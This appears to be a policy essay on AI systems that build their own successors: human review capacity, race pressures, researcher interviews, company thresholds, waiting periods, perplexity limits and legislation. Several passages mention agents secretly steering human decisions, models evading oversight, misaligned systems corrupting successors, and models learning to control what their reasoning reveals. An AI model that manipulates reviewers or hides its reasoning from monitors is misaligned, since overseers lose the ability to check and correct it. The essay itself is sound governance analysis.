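*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes the same problem in a project where researchers kept formal authority. Each of their decisions came to depend on a longer chain of agents' work than one person could inspect closely. The paper warns that people could become "reviewers who can only say 'yes'".

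Competition makes careful review harder to defend. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people examine about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human safety reviewers see at most about one in a million of all transcripts, not counting what staff read of their own agents' output in the course of their work. At the normal rate, reviewers would need almost two years to examine 5,000 flags from a single incident. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that it could do so enough.

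People may also defer to the systems they are supposed to check. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of research decisions in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. They would presumably have chosen some of those options anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human approval reflects independent judgement.

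Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without understanding is meaningless. If people approve everything, AI-assisted development differs from full delegation only in its paperwork. It might even be worse in one respect, because outsiders could see the paperwork and believe that somebody was in control.

This is a serious objection to relying on the mere presence of people, but it doesn't make full delegation any safer, because a loop that never stops for review has no review to improve or test. When people do review proposals, a company can strengthen a weak review by giving them more time, or test it by planting faulty proposals and counting how many they reject. If reviewers catch most of the planted faults, their approval is some evidence that a proposal is sound.

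### The fear of losing to someone less careful

Suppose a careful company keeps its reviews while a rival drops them. The rival may pull ahead, and the world's most powerful AI system would then belong to the less careful developer. The careful company might therefore decide it is safer to delegate everything and stay ahead.

Some rivals do seem to be in more of a hurry. In the Los Angeles Times article, Musk expects xAI's model improvement to become fully automated possibly by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. Leads can also be very short. OpenBrain is two months ahead in *AI 2027*, but in a follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), two strong American competitors are each only one month behind it. OpenBrain would then lose its lead if it spent two months on a single review.

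The argument holds only if the careful company would still control the system it had raced to build. If dropping the reviews leads it to build a misaligned system, winning the race does not put careful people in charge. Each rival can also reason the same way about the others, which would give every company, including the least careful, an excuse to delegate. Seeing the leader rush would confirm the others' fears.

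A company could try to compete by delegating more of the work while its people keep making the decisions. This is a good approach while the work takes most of the time, but it becomes weaker as the cycles get shorter, because the decisions then become the main delay. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead by going back to a safer system, and regains an advantage only because the US government shuts down rival American projects and sells it most of their compute.

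Companies have responded to the dilemma in different ways. Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has rejected the goal of "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of AI that operates within limits.

The fear of losing is most reasonable when the lead is small, the rival really is less careful, and no agreement with it is possible. Even then, the careful company has to weigh the risk that its rival builds a dangerous system first against the risk of building one itself because it stopped checking.

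### What 25 researchers thought

Field and colleagues' interviews are the most detailed account of how AI researchers think about these questions. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

The study's main finding is that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in the study's own chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Both numbers are best treated as approximate, because the interviewers used Claude to sort people's answers for the charts and a single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts.

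The interviews are stronger evidence that researchers worry about speed than that they worry about handing decisions to AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that automated AI research would amplify every other risk from AI. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, they feared that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind, and six raised concentration of power. These concerns match Ord's points about safeguards and widening leads, and they would apply to any sufficiently fast progress. The study's list of concerns does not include a misaligned system corrupting its successors, which is the danger most specific to delegation.

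The participants disagreed about whether AI development would reach that speed. Sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 participants who addressed the path to automated research expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Others thought AI would first need a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

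People at the companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field gives three possible explanations: believers are more likely to join AI companies, company researchers have watched their own systems exceed expectations, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. The second would be a reason to trust the company researchers more, and the other two to trust them less. Participants were also split on whether fixed limits that trigger a strong response would work, though almost all favoured more transparency.

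The disagreement most relevant to full delegation is about the final phase Field describes, in which AI systems carry out complete research cycles and the results improve when people stop overseeing them. The pessimists argued that companies would then have a reason to remove people entirely, and that people would lose control over AI development. The optimists answered that people could still set the goals and enjoy the benefits, such as faster science and better medicine. People do set the goal under full delegation, but the optimists' answer works only if the systems keep pursuing that goal as people intended, through many generations that nobody has examined.

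Aguirre, who called full autonomy probably the worst idea in the history of humanity, also worries about speed. In the Los Angeles Times article, he stresses that the process gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. Speed would be almost as strong a reason to oppose AI-assisted research at the same pace. Someone who objects to full autonomy in particular must also believe that people who still made the decisions would understand enough to see when to stop, and would sometimes stop.

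## Rules for when AI systems may build their successors

People can keep the decision about each new AI system only if someone has written down when they must make it. Scientists, companies and lawmakers have tried to do this with prohibitions, measured thresholds, waiting periods and limits on how capable a model may become. As of December 2026, most of the rules in force were companies' voluntary promises, which they could rewrite.

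### The Beijing red line

The simplest rule is that an AI system needs human permission to build a successor. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers building a new system of similar or greater ability, so it applies to successors trained from scratch. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

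The red line doesn't require measuring speed, and it means the same thing in Beijing and San Francisco. But it dates from a time when the people who approved an improvement had usually done much of the work themselves. The requirement for human "assistance" may have been a stronger protection than the requirement for approval, because a project that needs people's labour can't continue without them. Automating that labour removes this protection, so only the approval requirement remains.

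Someone who tells a system to keep improving itself for as long as it can has, in a sense, explicitly approved every generation that follows. On that reading, full delegation complies with the red line. A rule meant to prevent full delegation would have to require separate approval for each successor.

A rule would also have to say what counts as a successor. If every change to the harness needed permission, people would have so many to approve that they would soon stop reading them, but if only pretraining needed it, a long series of post-training changes could go through unexamined. The person approving a new system would also have little basis for refusing if the only evidence about it came from the system that built it.

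### Company thresholds

AI companies have mostly chosen to set thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require added safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in every company policy it studied, and gives automated AI research as one example. The table summarises OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

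| Policy | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
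| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has already been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with a higher level of security |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled or is expected to, plausibly because of AI | Security research, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review |

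The same facts could trigger one of these policies but not another. If AI tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic would be past its threshold, but OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed in its "Critical" definition.

OpenAI's "Critical" level has the strictest response, but its speed test could trigger that response late. The company would need about three months to confirm that a pace five times that of 2024 had lasted, and by then it would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could take effect sooner if people agreed on what counts as one. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is also met only after the speed-up has happened.

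Anthropic's rule applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of progress, so it can take effect before the doubling happens. The policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

The pace of research is an imperfect sign of how much of it a company has delegated to AI. A company could hand every research decision to AI and still progress at its old pace if ideas had become harder to find. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not meet its acceleration test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its other test, whether models could replace the whole research staff, would cover this case. Anthropic writes that the threshold is meant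 to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's old policy included a commitment to pause development, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

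Under its present policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to skip a review is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

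### Anthropic meets its own threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The disclosure appeared in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

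METR's estimate from five days earlier helps explain this distinction. The policy compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and with the pace the company would expect without AI's help. By METR's central figures, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But it would have been improving them 1.2 times as fast even without AI, so AI had multiplied its speed by about 1.7. That put the company at the threshold on the first comparison and slightly below it on the second. METR's uncertainty was much larger than that difference, so we can't tell from its estimate whether Anthropic had crossed the line.

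Relying on a forecast was sensible, because a warning is more useful before the acceleration than after it. However, a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the company making it has a stake in the answer. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Independent benchmarks gave no earlier warning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy organisation, reports that Epoch AI's tests in August showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities.

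The declaration made outside review harder for Anthropic to avoid, though it did not oblige the company to stop anything. If a risk report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must now see a nearly unredacted version. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. That report will be a good test of whether crossing the threshold gives the public more information than METR's heavily redacted report did.

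When METR's report came out, McCandlish promised new safety measures, ETV Bharat reported. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It was also checking whether major algorithmic advances were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. That check could catch an architecture that made a model's reasoning harder to read, even if it scored well on every other test.

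It is unclear how much the threshold influenced these steps. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also has strong reasons to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the original October filing as saying that the company's core plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

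### Building the ability to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of ...". The signatories wanted a way to slow development down but did not specify when it should be used.

IFP examined the argument behind the statement and agreed that preparation was justified, but found "pacing" too vague to be a policy. It proposed a conditional version, in which experts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift staff and compute towards safety research or towards putting existing AI to wider use.

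This is partly an answer to the objection that delay will lead to deaths. Amodei (2026) favours slowing down, but he illustrates the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the death of his father, from a disease that became curable only a few years later. Many other families could suffer similar losses if slower AI progress delayed cures. IFP replies that even paced progress might be much faster than today's, and that hospitals and laboratories could meanwhile make better use of the models they already have.

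A slowdown also has to give researchers time they can use to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. His claim is plausible for research on existing models, but nobody knows how well the results would apply to a much more capable successor.

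Competition between developers is the harder problem. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a credible pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, as well as agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. It argues that one company pausing alone would mostly change who is in the lead.

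Some people doubt that Anthropic means it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, as saying of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." The later six-week delay is some evidence against that view. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice, but it is still a short time to solve alignment.

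Estimates usually put US models six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies could slow down together for a few months without falling behind China. Amodei notes that some forms of cooperation between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

Any agreement would also have to deal with cheating. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. It adds that a company that secretly continued development could gain the lead. Existing arms-control regimes took decades to build.

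A secret self-improvement loop could be even harder to find than a secret training run. An inspector might count the chips in a data centre and confirm that they were running experiments, but would not learn whether a person or an AI system had chosen those experiments. Changes to a harness might use too little compute to stand out.

Inspectors inside the company could see more. Amodei wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, to check that companies keep their safety commitments and to report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment but complains that in practice companies are giving evaluators less access than employees have, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators would be of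 limited use if a company could keep them away from the projects it considered most valuable, which probably include automated research.

### A waiting period before each successor

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law to slow self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The model could do safety work in the meantime.

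Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The rule sets a minimum time between generations of models. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The two longer waits would leave room for the two-month review in the earlier example, but 14 days would not.

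Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to a dangerous level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he now likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85.

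Even a long wait might never apply to a system that improved only its own harness, because the wait begins when a company finishes training a frontier model. The exemption for safety work is sensible, because people need the best available tools to study a new model. But the training environments and interpretability tools used for safety work can also make models more capable, so somebody would have to decide which projects counted as safety.

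Outsiders could check compliance with a waiting period more easily than whether progress had doubled. They would need to know when training finished and when the model first worked on its successor. The rule also works even if nobody can define dangerous acceleration. Its value depends on what people do during the wait and whether they can extend it if they find something wrong.

### Limits measured by perplexity

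On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting the capability of the models themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

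The main yardstick would be perplexity, which is the pretraining loss on another scale (e raised to the power of the loss). A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI's figures for its own code, if they use natural logarithms, put GPT-3.5 at about 2.7 and the model that began to produce important new mathematics at about 2.1. A limit might say that nobody may train a model with a perplexity below 2.0 on an agreed text until they have shown that they can monitor it. (OpenAI has not proposed a number.)

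Perplexity gives a single figure for any language model and, unlike ordinary benchmarks, doesn't run out of difficult questions. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Companies could test their models on the same text, but a public text could leak into training data, and a secret one would require a trusted tester.

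Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if used as a limit.

The last objection is especially damaging because a limit on perplexity could encourage companies to build models that are harder to monitor, which is the problem OpenAI wants its first threshold to address. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company close to the limit would have a reason to do more of it. OpenAI's own research found that reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

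OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help if those evaluations counted heavily in the decision. The larger gap is enforcement. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI says it needs shared standards because it is making costly safety decisions alone. In September, for example, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

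### What the law requires inside a company

Self-improvement would begin with models that the public can't use, so laws about product releases could miss it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But no official has to approve a successor before the company builds it, and the law doesn't require a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI systems.

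New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that followed its framework and reported what the law required could still delegate the whole research loop to AI systems.

A company can also write a framework to comply with the law that is separate from the one it writes for itself. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for adding to its main policy a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz discusses this criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

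The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to assess and reduce severe risks continuously throughout a model's life, including during development before the model goes on the market. This could cover an AI system training its successor. But signing is voluntary, and companies that sign have a lot of freedom to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

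Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. A regulator could therefore receive every document the law requires and still not know that a company was close to full delegation.

### What governments could add

Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and Clark, want governments to consider requiring standard reports from frontier AI companies. The reports would cover AI's share of research contributions, the pace of algorithmic progress, how companies divide spending between people and compute, and their procedures for giving AI systems wider access. Independent bodies could also evaluate a system before a company used it internally, or station staff inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants.

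Stronger options would restrict the research itself. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a set period, require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks, and work with data centres on ways to pause particular research workloads. A targeted pause could stop a self-improvement loop while hospitals and businesses kept using the same company's models. It would work only if the data centre could distinguish research from customer use and the company could not secretly move the research elsewhere.

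Amodei would also go further than existing law by requiring risk assessments whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally, and by letting regulators block either step. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that assessments and audits would have "teeth", because a company could evade them with documents that met the rules without revealing the danger.

Other critics consider the whole approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would remove the temptation to sacrifice safety for a lead, at least among companies that obeyed it. But it would need a test that could identify a superintelligent system before anyone had built one. If it banned only the final result, it might also leave companies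 free to run the self-improvement loop that leads to it.

A government could abuse any power strong enough to stop a dangerous project. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Outsiders had no way to judge whether the order was justified. Published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal would make such powers harder to misuse, though a company only weeks ahead of its competitors could lose its lead during an appeal that took months.

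US courts might strike down some controls. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines likely challenges under the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Requiring companies to get approval before building a model could also raise due process questions, such as whether a company that was refused had a fair chance to contest the decision. Lawmakers would need to settle these questions before an emergency, because a rule that a court suspends during rapid self-improvement might be reinstated too late to matter.

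IFP therefore starts with measures that would be useful even if fears about automated research proved wrong. Its 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, better security for model weights, and a consortium to develop ways of verifying what companies do with their chips. It also calls for a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether inspectors can check compliance without seeing a company's secrets. If they can, a company that offered to pause if its rivals did too would have one less reason to put off pausing.
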